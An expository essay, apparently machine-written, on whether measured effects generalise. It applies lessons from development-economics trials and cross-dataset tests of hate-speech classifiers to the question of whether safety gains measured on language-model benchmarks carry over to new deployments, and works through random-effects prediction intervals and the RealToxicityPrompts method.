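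A programme's effect can depend on which organisation runs it, a moderator that researchers often overlook. Tessa Bold and colleagues, in *Scaling-up What Works* (2013), studied a Kenyan scheme that gave schools an extra teacher on a short-term contract. Earlier trials run by charities had found that such teachers raised test scores. In the new trial, scores rose in schools where a charity ran the scheme but not in schools where the government ran it.

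Other programmes show a similar pattern. Vivalt (2020), the published article on the AidGrade data, found smaller effects when a government ran the programme than when academics or charities did, even after adjusting for study size. Geography mattered less in the 2019 analysis, where effects were larger in the Middle East and North Africa than in the reference region but did not differ measurably in East Asia, Latin America or South Asia.

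These patterns leave most of the variation unexplained. For each combination of programme and outcome, Vivalt picked the one study characteristic that best fitted the results. It explained about two-thirds of the variation in deworming's effect on weight, a fifth of the variation in cash transfers' effect on enrolment, and only about 6% of the variation in their effect on attendance. These figures may be too high. The weight and attendance figures each come from only eight or nine studies, and with so few, some characteristic will usually fit by luck.

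For a language model, the implementer is the company or school that deploys it. The developer may have measured the gain with no standing instructions and no tools, while a bank that deploys the model adds both. As in Kenya's government schools, a change that works when its designer implements it could have no effect when someone else does, even if its formal description is identical.

### Early sites and published results

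If the first sites to try a programme are unusual, repeating the trial many times can give a precise but wrong answer. Hunt Allcott, in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), examined 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households, of an American programme that sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even though Allcott had detailed data to adjust for differences between households. Utilities in more environmentalist areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy.

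In Findley and colleagues' formula, the resulting bias equals the share of the population left out of the study, multiplied by the difference between the average effect on those included and on those left out. Suppose existing benchmarks cover the kinds of prompts that make up 20% of harmful requests in real use, and the gain is 10 points on these prompts and 3 points on the rest. The benchmarks then overstate the average gain by 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 5.6 points, and the true average is 4.4 points.

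Selection can also happen after trials end, when only some results are published. *Generalisability* describes a study by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that are meant to get more people to use a service. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American units that run nudges for governments. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. EGAP also cites a project that repeated 100 published psychology experiments, in which only 47% of the original effects fell within the new study's 95% interval.

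Vivalt, however, found surprisingly little sign of selective publication in the development studies, especially the randomised ones. So selective publication doesn't explain all the variation between sites, and how much it matters seems to differ by field. Safety benchmarks look more like the nudge studies, because a developer can run a dozen benchmarks and report only the best five results in the release announcement.

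Some programmes succeed in many places. *The Generalizability Puzzle*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, mentions seven coordinated trials, in seven countries, of an intensive "graduation" programme for the very poor, which typically combines a productive asset such as livestock with training and temporary support. Most found positive effects. Because researchers planned the trials together, this is better evidence of a general effect than seven unrelated successes would be, but positive effects in most trials don't rule out a failure at the next site.

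### The average gain and the next gain

Suppose a developer tests a safety improvement on five benchmarks and finds gains of 22, 15, 9, 4 and 0 points, an average of 10. How large a gain should the developer expect on a sixth?

Vivalt uses what statisticians call a random-effects model, in which each measured result has three parts:

$$Y_i = \mu + \eta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here μ is the average true effect across all sites, η is the amount by which the true effect at site i differs from that average, and ε is sampling error. τ is the standard deviation of η. A larger sample at each site reduces ε, and more sites give a better estimate of μ, but neither reduces τ.

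For now, ignore sampling error within each benchmark and treat the five as random draws from a normal population of benchmarks. Their standard deviation, s, is 8.7 points. With k benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for μ and the 95% prediction interval for the next benchmark are

$$\bar{Y} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{Y} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

When k is 5, the multiplier t is 2.78, so the interval for the average gain is about −1 to 21 points and the interval for the sixth benchmark is about −17 to 37. With 50 benchmarks and the same average and spread, the first interval would shrink to about 7.5 to 12.5, but the second would still be about −8 to 28. The developer could then be confident that the training helped on average and still not know whether it would help on the next benchmark.

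Even when a prediction interval includes zero, one sign can be much more likely than the other. In the five-benchmark example, the same assumptions give about an 82% chance that the sixth gain is positive. That may be enough for a school choosing between two versions that cost the same, but it is less reassuring to a regulator, who has to worry about the 18% chance that safety doesn't improve.

Ignoring sampling error does little harm if each benchmark has 1,000 prompts. Each gain then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and sampling error accounts for about 3% of the variance between the five results. With 100 prompts per benchmark, it would account for about a third, and the gain would look more variable in the raw results than it is.

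The model is also useful when someone has run a small test on the target. Its best estimate of the true gain there is a weighted average of the test result and μ, with this weight on the test:

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where σ is the test's standard error. Suppose a small test at the bank finds no gain, with a standard error of 5 points. Taking τ as 8.6 and μ as 10, the weight is about 0.75, so the estimate is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points. The more the gain varies between benchmarks, the less their average should count against even a small local test.

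### Why benchmarks are not a random sample

The calculation assumes that the five benchmarks are a random sample from a defined population, but they aren't. There is no list of all possible safety benchmarks to draw from. Researchers build a benchmark when a harm interests them and they can write prompts for it, and developers then choose which ones to run. Trials in economics have a similar weakness, since their participants are often the people who were available or willing. But their sites are at least separate places, whereas benchmarks can contain prompts copied from one another.

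Suppose the benchmarks with gains of 22, 15 and 9 points all took their prompts from the same pool. Averaging them into one result leaves three independent results: 15.3, 4 and 0. The overall average falls from 10 to 6.4 points. The interval for the average widens to about −13 to 26, and the prediction interval to about −33 to 46. The same problem arises in social science, where *Meta-Analysis of Conditional Cash Transfers* covers 94 studies from only 47 programmes.

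The normal curve also fits poorly because gains have an upper limit. A model with an unsafe rate of 12% on the sixth benchmark cannot gain more than 12 points there, even if the interval extends further. Gains will be close to zero on benchmarks where the old model was already nearly perfect, so those results can't show whether the training works.

If a developer also adjusts refusal training until scores on well-known benchmarks improve, those benchmarks resemble Allcott's first ten sites, and the gain on them will probably overstate the gain on the next benchmark. The interval of −17 to 37 could therefore be too narrow and centred too high, and it mainly illustrates how little five benchmarks can show. How far actual safety benchmarks agree with each other has to be measured separately.

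### What results must share

Before averaging the five gains or measuring their spread, a developer should check that they measure the same thing. In *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (2024), the political scientists Tara Slough and Scott Tyson work out what this requires. They treat external validity as a property of a mechanism, not of a single finding. The same mechanism may operate in two places, yet two studies of it may give different numbers because they compared different things or measured the outcome differently.

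*Sign congruence external validity and replication* proves that two studies must have essentially the same design ("harmonized", in its term) for their estimates to tell us about any kind of external validity, whether we compare the signs of the estimates or their sizes. This goes against the common view that any replication helps show whether a result generalises.

In a made-up example, one benchmark's scorer counts only complete instructions as unsafe, and training lowers the unsafe rate from 20% to 5%, a drop of 15 points. Another benchmark's scorer also counts partial help, and the rate falls from 40% to 36%, a drop of 4 points. The training may have worked equally well on both sets of prompts by turning full instructions into vague hints. Someone who entered 15 and 4 into the random-effects model would treat a difference between scorers as variation between prompts.

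Results are easier to make comparable for language models than for social programmes. Vivalt (2016), in *How much do impact evaluations (really) help policymaking?*, notes that very few papers on a given programme share more than a couple of outcomes with any other paper, and nobody can go back and measure what a study failed to record. A developer can save a model's answers and have one scorer grade them all. The developer should also use the same two model versions, standing instructions and number of tries throughout.

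Exact harmonisation may be impractical, since no two studies are identical. But given the proof, anyone who wants to combine results should explain why the remaining differences in design don't matter.

### Carrying over the mechanism

*The Generalizability Puzzle* recommends asking why people responded as they did in a study and whether the same reasons apply in the new place, rather than how many times a study must succeed before others can rely on it. The article comes from J-PAL, an MIT research centre that runs many of these trials. In one of its examples, an Indian programme gave parents lentils when they brought their children for vaccination. In communities around the camps that offered lentils, 39% of children completed the schedule, compared with 6% in the control communities. Lentils may not appeal to parents elsewhere, but trials in many countries have found that small costs and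 rewards have a large effect on preventive care.

The method can also prevent a bad transfer. In Kenya, a short video and some statistics about the higher HIV rates of older men cut teenage pregnancies with such men by more than 60%. When Rwanda's government considered the same programme, J-PAL listed the conditions it depended on, including that girls did not already know older men were riskier. A two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls did know, and that they greatly overestimated how common HIV was. Only 1.7% of the students surveyed chose the correct range for the HIV rate among men in their twenties, which was below 2%, and 42% put the rate above 20%. Accurate statistics might have encouraged unprotected sex, so J-PAL advised against the programme.

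The survey cost far less than a trial, and a developer could run a similar check. If refusal training works by teaching the model to recognise a stated harmful goal, the developer can count how many of the school's harmful requests state one. If few do, the developer has good reason not to expect the benchmark gain at the school.

As with the bed nets, a high count would be weaker evidence, since poor implementation can block a mechanism that is present. In its article, J-PAL treats such cases as failures of local implementation, not of the original finding. This distinction is reasonable for a researcher but doesn't help the school, whose pupils get the unsafe answers either way.

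### Testing transfer directly

A developer who wants evidence of transfer can start by writing down the target population, the scorer and the smallest gain that would count as success, before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer can easily find a target that fits the results. If the training had no effect at all and a developer tested 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 64%. Vivalt recommends specifying subgroup analyses in advance for this reason. Few researchers are this explicit about their targets. Findley and colleagues sampled more than 1,000 social science articles and found that about 65% mentioned external validity, but very few contained a dedicated discussion of it.

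To check how well it can predict the gain on a new benchmark, the developer can hold out each benchmark in turn and predict its gain from the average of the others, as Vivalt did with development studies. For gains of 22, 15, 9, 4 and 0 points, the errors are 15, 6.25, 1.25, 7.5 and 12.5 points, an average of 8.5. Holding out a random tenth of the prompts from every benchmark instead would make the predictions look much more accurate, because prompts in the same benchmark share authors, templates and usually a scorer. A held-out benchmark must also play no part in designing the training. If the developer has used its score to choose between versions, the benchmark is part of the source population.

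**Vary the conditions on purpose.** To avoid mistaking a proxy for a moderator, EGAP recommends having the researcher set the moderator. A tester can write each request in a plain and a disguised form, in two languages, and run both model versions on all four. Changing one feature at a time shows which feature matters, but it can miss combinations. These gains are invented:

| | English | Swahili |
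|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 points | 18 points |
| Disguised | 15 points | −2 points |

Starting from plain English, the tester would find that Swahili reduces the gain by 2 points and disguise reduces it by 5. The tester might then add the two reductions and expect a gain of 13 points with both. Findley and colleagues warn of this mistake in social science, where a result may hold when either the year or the outcome measure changes but not when both do. Testing every combination avoids the mistake, though six yes-or-no features make 64 combinations. Testing that many would usually be too expensive in a social trial, but with a language model the main work is writing and checking the prompts.

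In *Elements of External Validity* (2023), Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman distinguish four ways a study can differ from its target: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For a safety change, the tester could vary the prompts, the form of the training, the scorer and the deployment settings. Egami and Hartman also separate predicting an effect's size from the easier task of predicting its sign, for which they propose deliberately varying the conditions and testing in how many of them the effect is positive.

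Suppose a tester tries five conditions and calculates a p-value for each, meaning the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if the training had no benefit there. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by 5, the next by 4, and so on. (If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the earlier value replaces it.)

| Claim: the gain is positive in | p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
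|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 condition | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| at least 2 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| at least 3 | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 |
| at least 4 | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| all 5 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

At the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the training helped in at least three of the five conditions. The third row illustrates why the multipliers work. If the training helped in two or fewer conditions, at least three had no benefit, and at least one of their p-values must be among the three smallest. The chance that any of three such p-values falls below 0.05/3 is at most 5%, so the tester multiplies by 3. The conditions don't need to be independent.

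To extend the conclusion to the school, the tester has to assume that the school's gain lies between the smallest and largest gains in the five conditions tested. Then if all five gains are positive, the school's is too. This assumption is weaker than the one re-weighting needs, since nobody has to know the exact mix of prompts, but it fails if the school has a feature that none of the five conditions included, such as photographs. If the result shows only that at least three of the five gains are positive, the school could still resemble one of the other two.

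## Toxicity classifiers tested on other datasets

Since about 2018, researchers have been testing detectors of hate speech and toxic language on one another's datasets, which shows how well findings from one dataset carry over to others. These detectors are classifiers that label a post as, for example, "hateful" or "normal". Websites use them to moderate posts, and developers use them to score text written by language models. Although a detector's score is not a safety gain, replacing a detector with a better one raises the same question as changing a language model, which is whether the improvement holds on posts that someone else collected and labelled.

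### How the test works

Researchers train a toxicity classifier on one part of a dataset, then test it on the rest of that dataset and, without further training, on other datasets. Repeating this for every dataset produces a matrix of scores, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

Most studies report F1, which combines two rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a detector flags 120 posts, 80 of them hateful. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 67%. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags, is 80%. F1 is

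$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.73, or 73 points out of 100. The same calculation for the normal posts gives 97. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 85. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, which gives 94. A detector that never flagged anything would score 47 on macro-F1 but 85 on weighted F1, so a high weighted score can mean very little when hateful posts are rare.

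Dmonte, Arya and colleagues (2024) built such a matrix from eight datasets in *Towards Generalized Offensive Language Identification*. This part shows macro-F1 for BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classification.

| Training set | Test: OLID (tweets) | Test: TCC (Wikipedia) | Test: HateX (Twitter, Gab) | Test: OHS (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | 81 | 85 | 62 | 57 |
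| TCC | 75 | 88 | 63 | 57 |
| HateX | 50 | 72 | 78 | 62 |
| OHS | 42 | 50 | 39 | 77 |

The detector trained on OLID does better on the Wikipedia comments than on its own test set, but only because the Wikipedia test is easier. Comparing detectors within a column avoids this problem because they are all tested on the same posts. On the Wikipedia comments, the detector trained on OLID scores 3 points lower than the one trained on TCC, and the detector trained on the Reddit data scores 38 points lower.

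### Large falls, from 2018 onwards

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews the early results. Gröndahl and co-authors (2018) found that two types of neural network lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) repeated the test with BERT on four datasets and found losses of 2 to 30 points.

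Later studies used more datasets and found similar results. Antypas and Camacho-Collados brought together 13 Twitter datasets in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023). One of their detectors scored 87 on the sexism dataset it was trained on and 52 on another dataset that also covers sexism. Across all the pairs of training and test datasets in Dmonte and colleagues' results, BERT averages 80 when tested on the dataset it was trained on and 59 when tested on a different one.

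Some of these drops are partly due to inflated scores on the original dataset. Arango and co-authors took two methods that had reported the best results on one dataset and found that both scored about 30 points lower on a newer one. They also found mistakes in the original tests. One team had extracted features from the training and test posts together. The other had duplicated the rarer kind of post before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets.

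### Does the better detector stay better?

The drop in a detector's score on a new dataset doesn't show whether its improvement over another detector holds there. If both detectors lose 20 points, the gap between them is unchanged.

Dmonte and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the same eight datasets. On average, the LSTM scores 72 when tested on the dataset it was trained on and 51 on the others, compared with 80 and 59 for BERT. BERT is about 8 points better in both cases, but both models lose about 21 points on other datasets. Individual scores vary a lot around these averages.

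| Training set | BERT's gain over the LSTM at home | Average gain on the other seven | Number of the seven that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHSD | 4.0 | 16.9 | 7 |
| HASOC | 10.5 | 5.9 | 6 |
| HatEval | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4 |
| HateX | 7.4 | 13.1 | 6 |
| OHS | 7.6 | −5.2 | 3 |
| OLID | 9.5 | 4.9 | 6 |
| TCC | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5 |
| TRAC | 17.4 | 17.8 | 7 |

BERT beats the LSTM in all eight comparisons where the models are trained and tested on the same dataset, and in 44 of the 56 (79%) where they are tested on a different one. The size of the gain was much harder to predict. The correlation between the gain on the same dataset and the average gain on the others is about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight training sets. When the models are trained on OHS, BERT does worse than the LSTM on average across the other datasets, but this depends on one odd result. The LSTM trained on OHS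 scores 81 on TRAC, well above the 69 of the LSTM trained on TRAC itself. Without that result, BERT would have an average gain of about 1 point for OHS.

When two detectors score similarly, the one chosen for its higher score on the dataset it was trained on may do worse on unfamiliar posts. fBERT is a version of BERT with extra training on more than a million offensive posts. When both are trained and tested on the same dataset, BERT beats fBERT on seven of eight datasets, by about 3 points on average over all eight. When they are tested on other datasets, BERT scores between 2 and 3 points worse than fBERT. Most of this reversal comes from two training sets, HASOC and OHS.

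Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models...*, tested how well classifiers transfer between datasets, using nine datasets and four types of model: BERT, the related ALBERT, and two simpler classifiers, fastText and a support vector machine. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, report that the 2021 study concluded that transfer depends most on the choice of model, its score on test data from the dataset it was trained on, and the kind of language it detects. Toxicity and offensiveness depend more on particular words than hate speech does, so classifiers that detect them transfer better.

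Antypas and Camacho-Collados also found some evidence that model rankings carry over to new data. They trained five models on all their datasets together, and the models ranked in the same order on those datasets' test sets as on a new set of tweets. But the new set has only 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful.

### Topic

The causes of these drops in performance matter because some are easier to correct than others. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, isolated the effect of topic. They trained BERT on 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, then tested it on tweets. They also sorted the comments into 20 topics with a program that groups texts by vocabulary. Eleven of these topics, containing 54% of the comments, were about matters such as sources, deletions and page layout.

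Few people on Twitter discuss page layout. When the researchers trained detectors only on those eleven topics, the detectors flagged many ordinary tweets, apparently because they had learned to treat anything unlike discussions about editing as toxic. Removing only the normal comments on those topics from the full training dataset raised macro-F1 on the tweets from 89 to 91 and improved accuracy on all four kinds of abuse and on normal tweets. The score on the original dataset's test set stayed at 89, so a developer who looked only at that test would have seen no reason to make the change.

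They also ruled out two other explanations. Tripling the training data while keeping the share of toxic comments fixed made no difference. Changing that share helped the classifier catch more abuse, but it also wrongly flagged more normal tweets.

In a selection diagram, a change of topic alters the mix of posts but not any post's correct label. Re-weighting can therefore correct a measured score for this change, provided the test set includes all the topics and nothing else differs.

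### Collection by keyword and by author

Hateful posts are rare, so most researchers search for them. Waseem and Hovy built one widely used Twitter dataset by searching for slurs and terms about minorities, and for people who used them often. As a result, the dataset has many tweets about women in sport. Keyword searches can also make a word look like a better sign of hate than it is. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained one detector only on HateX, a dataset built by searching for words from lists of hateful terms. It labelled a birthday greeting between friends as sexist because it contained a crude insult. Their detector trained on all the datasets labelled the greeting correctly.

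Wiegand and co-authors (2019) compared datasets by how their creators collected them. Detectors trained on any of three datasets scored above 70 on the other two, while combinations with other datasets scored around 60 or less. Wiegand and co-authors attribute the difference to the three datasets' less biased sampling and larger share of explicit abuse. Swamy and co-authors found that detectors transfer better if more of their training posts are abusive. Yin and Zubiaga point out that this evidence conflicts, since two of the datasets that transferred best in the Wiegand study had the fewest abusive posts.

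A similar problem can arise when a few people wrote most of the hateful posts in a dataset and their posts are in both the training and test sets. A detector can then score well on that dataset by learning those people's habits, which will not help it detect hateful posts by anyone else. Nasir, Sharma and Jaidka (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, credit Arango and co-authors with showing that these tests need to take the number of authors into account.

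Re-weighting by topic fixes neither problem, because the collection method also affects which words appear with which labels within a topic. Results can therefore still differ between datasets when topic is held fixed, so topic alone is not an S-admissible set.

### Label definitions and annotators

The detector was trained on Wikipedia comments using a broad definition of toxicity that covered anything rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested it on tweets that other teams had labelled under four definitions. The detector flagged 94% of the "abusive" tweets, 62% of the "hateful" ones, 35% of the "racist" ones and 26% of the "sexist" ones.

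The combined test set made it hard to see that the detector did worse on the less common kinds of offensive tweets. Nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets were "abusive", so the detector caught about 80% of them overall and had a macro-F1 of about 90. It would have caught 54% if the four kinds had been equally common.

The four groups also differ in how much explicit profanity their tweets contain. The detector caught almost every tweet full of explicit profanity, regardless of group, and mostly missed the subtler ones. Similarly, the average gain in the worked example depended on whether the school's requests were explicit or implicit, which nobody had recorded.

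A change in the definition of toxicity is harder to correct for than a change of topic because the same post can have a different correct label in each dataset. Re-weighting cannot correct for a change in how posts are scored, so someone has to relabel them or decide which definition to use for the target.

Labels also depend on which annotators apply the definitions. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a certain post hateful. A random panel of five would still label it normal by majority vote about 32% of the time, even with the same guidelines. In a dataset of 100,000 English tweets by Toraman and co-authors, all five annotators agreed on only 38% of tweets. Comparisons between datasets can't show how much the choice of annotators matters, because the guidelines usually change too. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same posts and guidelines to different groups of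 people.

### Five topics, one procedure

That dataset comes from Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, which tests how topic affects a classifier's performance while holding most other things constant. They collected 20,000 English tweets on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports) using the same keyword method, and one group of 20 annotators labelled them all as hateful, offensive or normal. Toraman et al. then trained BERT on one topic at a time and tested it on the others.

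On average, a detector trained on another topic reached 96% of the score of one trained on the target topic. In a matching Turkish dataset, the figure was 92%. The lowest figure in English was 91%, when the target topic was gender. Detectors trained on sports lost the most when tested on other topics.

These percentages overstate how well the detectors work on other topics, because the study used weighted F1 and about two-thirds of the English tweets are normal. A detector that labeled every tweet normal would score 52, while detectors trained on the target topic average 82. Detectors trained on other topics keep 96% of that average score, but only about 89% of the improvement over 52. Hateful tweets make up only 7% of the total, so a detector could get much worse at finding them with little effect on its score.

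Toraman and colleagues also tested two existing outside models, so the data collection and labelling differed as well as the topic mix. One, trained on HateX, scored 77 without retraining, which is 94% of BERT's 82. The other, HateBERT, reached only 56% of BERT's score on a version with two labels. A change of procedure can therefore lower the score slightly or substantially.

The five-topic study shows that scores need not drop much on a new topic when one team collects and labels everything in the same way. Results elsewhere look worse partly because a change of topic often comes with a change of definition. Bourgeade and colleagues trained detectors on two datasets about race and tested them on tweets labelled for misogyny. The detectors scored between 36 and 42, while a detector that never flagged anything would score about 36. The race datasets had no examples of misogyny labelled as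 hateful, whereas annotators for the five-topic study applied one general definition to every topic.

A detector's score fell from 87 to 52 across the two sexism datasets, which also suggests that how a dataset is made can matter more than its topic. But the five-topic study can't show which part of the process makes the difference, because it kept the collection method, the definitions and the annotators all the same.

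### A representative day on Twitter

All of these tests compare one research dataset with another. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead compared research datasets with ordinary use. They randomly sampled from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each sampled tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

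Average precision summarises how precise a detector is at each level of recall when it ranks posts from most to least likely to be hateful. Across models, languages and countries, the detectors' mean average precision was 40% on research datasets, 9.4% on posts from the real day, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that researchers wrote to probe known weaknesses.

Part of this gap arises because hateful posts are rare in real use, and it would exist even if the detectors recognised hate equally well everywhere. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hateful posts and 5% of the others. When 30% of posts are hateful, 87% of its flags are correct, but that falls to 10% when only 0.7% of posts are hateful. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.7% on the real day and about 30% on a dataset where 30% of posts are hateful. The fall from 40% to 9.4% is therefore a poor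 measure of how much worse the detectors became at recognising hate, although a moderator would still have to deal with the false alarms.

Comparing two detectors on the same posts avoids this problem. The table shows average precision for the best open-source detector in each language and for Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit.

| Language | Research data: open-source | Research data: Perspective | Real day: open-source | Real day: Perspective |
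|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.8 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| English | 38.2 | 58.9 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| French | 35.7 | 40.1 | 16.0 | 37.7 |
| German | 64.3 | 53.6 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 90.2 | 65.5 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 18.7 | 30.9 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 54.9 | 50.9 | 11.6 | 34.1 |
| Turkish (Perspective does not officially support it) | 32.1 | 31.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 |

The open-source detector outscores Perspective on research data in five languages, but on the real day's tweets it leads only in German, by half a point. In Indonesian, it leads by 25 points on research data and trails by 8 on the real day's tweets. Tonneau and colleagues think Perspective does well because its developers optimised it for real use and unfamiliar data. These comparisons are imprecise because, at a rate of 0.7%, 20,000 tweets include only about 140 hateful ones. A small version of Llama 3.1, a general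 language model, scored between 1 and 7 on the real day's tweets in every language.

Tonneau and colleagues also found evidence for two of the causes above, differences in topic and in the groups targeted. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate in German but is uncommon in research datasets. Across the twelve samples, detectors did better where the groups researchers had studied more closely matched the groups people attacked (correlation 0.76). The amount of labelled data in a language did not correlate significantly with performance.

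The definition of hate speech also affects how well a detector scores. On average, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector ranked highest were offensive but not hateful. In Nigeria, an open-source detector scored 30.9 and Perspective scored 8.6, possibly because the annotators' guidelines drew on the same definition as the open-source detector's training data.

### Language models and moderation models

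Newer language models have not removed the problem. Nasir and colleagues reported cross-dataset F1 scores of 95 to 100 for detectors built on Llama and Vicuna, two models from 2023, but it is doubtful that these results show transfer. For each test set, they reported only the best combination of model and training data. They suspected that the models' original training data included three of the nine datasets. They had also tuned some of the underlying models on examples from all nine.

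A prompted model needs no training on any of the datasets, but it still has to guess how each dataset's creators used their labels. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, compared GPT5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with a 4-billion-parameter model that they had tuned on 36 hate speech datasets. On 17 tasks from nine of those datasets, GPT5-mini averaged 55 and the tuned model averaged 70. The gap was 3 points when the task was to decide whether a tweet is offensive, and 29 points on HateX, where the model had to choose between several labels. This suggests that much of GPT5-mini's deficit came from unfamiliar labelling conventions rather than a failure to recognise abuse.

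GPT5-mini won three tasks. On the main HatEval task, it scored 67, compared with 57 for the tuned model and 56 for the same type of model trained only on HatEval. Bourgeade and colleagues had already noticed that detectors trained on HatEval do badly on its own test set, probably because the training and test sets differ. Testing a model on the same dataset it was trained on can therefore still involve a change of population.

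Specialised moderation models, which companies use to filter users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, have the same difficulty with new definitions. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark based on the detailed rules of the games platform Roblox, with categories such as attempts to move users to another platform. The paper reports that most existing moderation models did poorly on it, including ones with competitive scores on public safety benchmarks. Some had an F1 below 30. The benchmark comes from the developers of a competing model, but one would expect this result when a benchmark has rules that the training data did not cover.

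Changing the dataset can also reduce a classifier's performance more than changing the language. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on English tweets and tested it on a second dataset in English, French and Arabic. The drop in performance on the English part measures the effect of the new dataset, and any further drop in French or Arabic measures the effect of language. The dataset effect was much larger. It partly reflects an unusual mix of labels, since only 12% of the English posts in the second dataset counted as normal.

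### When pooling datasets helps

Training on several datasets at once works well if the pool includes data from the target dataset. Dmonte and colleagues trained BERT on all eight of their datasets, and it averaged 79 across the eight test sets, almost matching the average of 80 for eight separate detectors, each trained for its own test. Edman and colleagues found a small benefit from pooling. Their pooled model beat separately trained ones in 14 of 17 tasks and averaged 70 against 68.

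Pooling datasets can help more when they share a topic and the target dataset's own training data doesn't represent its test data well. Bourgeade and colleagues combined four datasets on hate against women, and scores on one of them, Evalita, were 15 to 18 points higher than with training on Evalita alone.

Pooling datasets looks much less useful when the pool leaves out the target dataset. For each test set, Dmonte and colleagues trained BERT on the other seven datasets. It averaged 59, the same as when it was trained on just one other dataset. On the seven test sets other than OLID, a detector trained on OLID alone averaged 66, while detectors trained on OLID plus six other datasets averaged 58, perhaps because the datasets' labels conflicted. Pooling did improve the older LSTM's average, by about 9 points.

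Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested whether more varied training data helps when the amount of data stays the same. They drew a sample from all their datasets, equal in size to the best single dataset, and trained four language models on each of the two. Average scores were 3 to 10 points higher with the mixed sample. Most of this comparison does not test transfer, because the mixed sample includes training data from every dataset in the average.

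The 171 new tweets are a better test. On these tweets, training on the mixed sample gave scores 10 to 25 points higher than training on the best single dataset. It also beat training on the full pool of 58,213 tweets by 7 to 22 points for all four models, although the full pool gave higher scores on the familiar datasets. Half of the mixed sample was hateful, compared with under a third of the full pool, so the balance of labels may explain part of the difference. The test included only 20 hateful tweets, so the exact sizes of these gaps are also unreliable.

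If some labelled data from the target is available, the order of training matters too. Ren and colleagues compared two methods. The first trained a detector on the original and new datasets at the same time, and the second trained it on the original and then on a few hundred examples from the new one. The first method lowered the score on the original English test by 3 to 4 points and raised the score on the multilingual data by 8 to 43 points. The second needed less new data but lowered the original score by 4 to 9 times as much. A developer who uses the second method to adapt a detector to a new group of users should therefore test it again on the old group.

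## Toxicity reductions in text generators, across prompts, languages and scorers

Developers can score a language model's text with a toxicity classifier, change the model, score it again on the same prompts and report the drop in toxic text as a safety gain. Other researchers have since checked such gains using new languages, new prompts, human raters and later versions of the same classifier.

### Scoring continuations of a prompt

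Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, set up the test that much later work has copied. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit and cut each one in half. A language model then continued the first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. Jigsaw's Perspective classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic. They reported two figures:

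- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, had a toxicity probability of 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on the rest. Further training on non-toxic text lowered these figures to 59% and 23%. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs helped less on both kinds of prompt, lowering the figures only to 81% and 43%. Further training reduced toxicity by slightly more points on toxic prompts than on the rest (29 against 25), but by a smaller proportion (a third against a half).

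Scoring each prompt by the worst of its 25 continuations makes gains look larger than they would to someone who reads only one. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 48% would mean that about 2.6% of single continuations were toxic, and 23% would mean about 1.0%. The 25-point gain would then be about 1.5 points per continuation.

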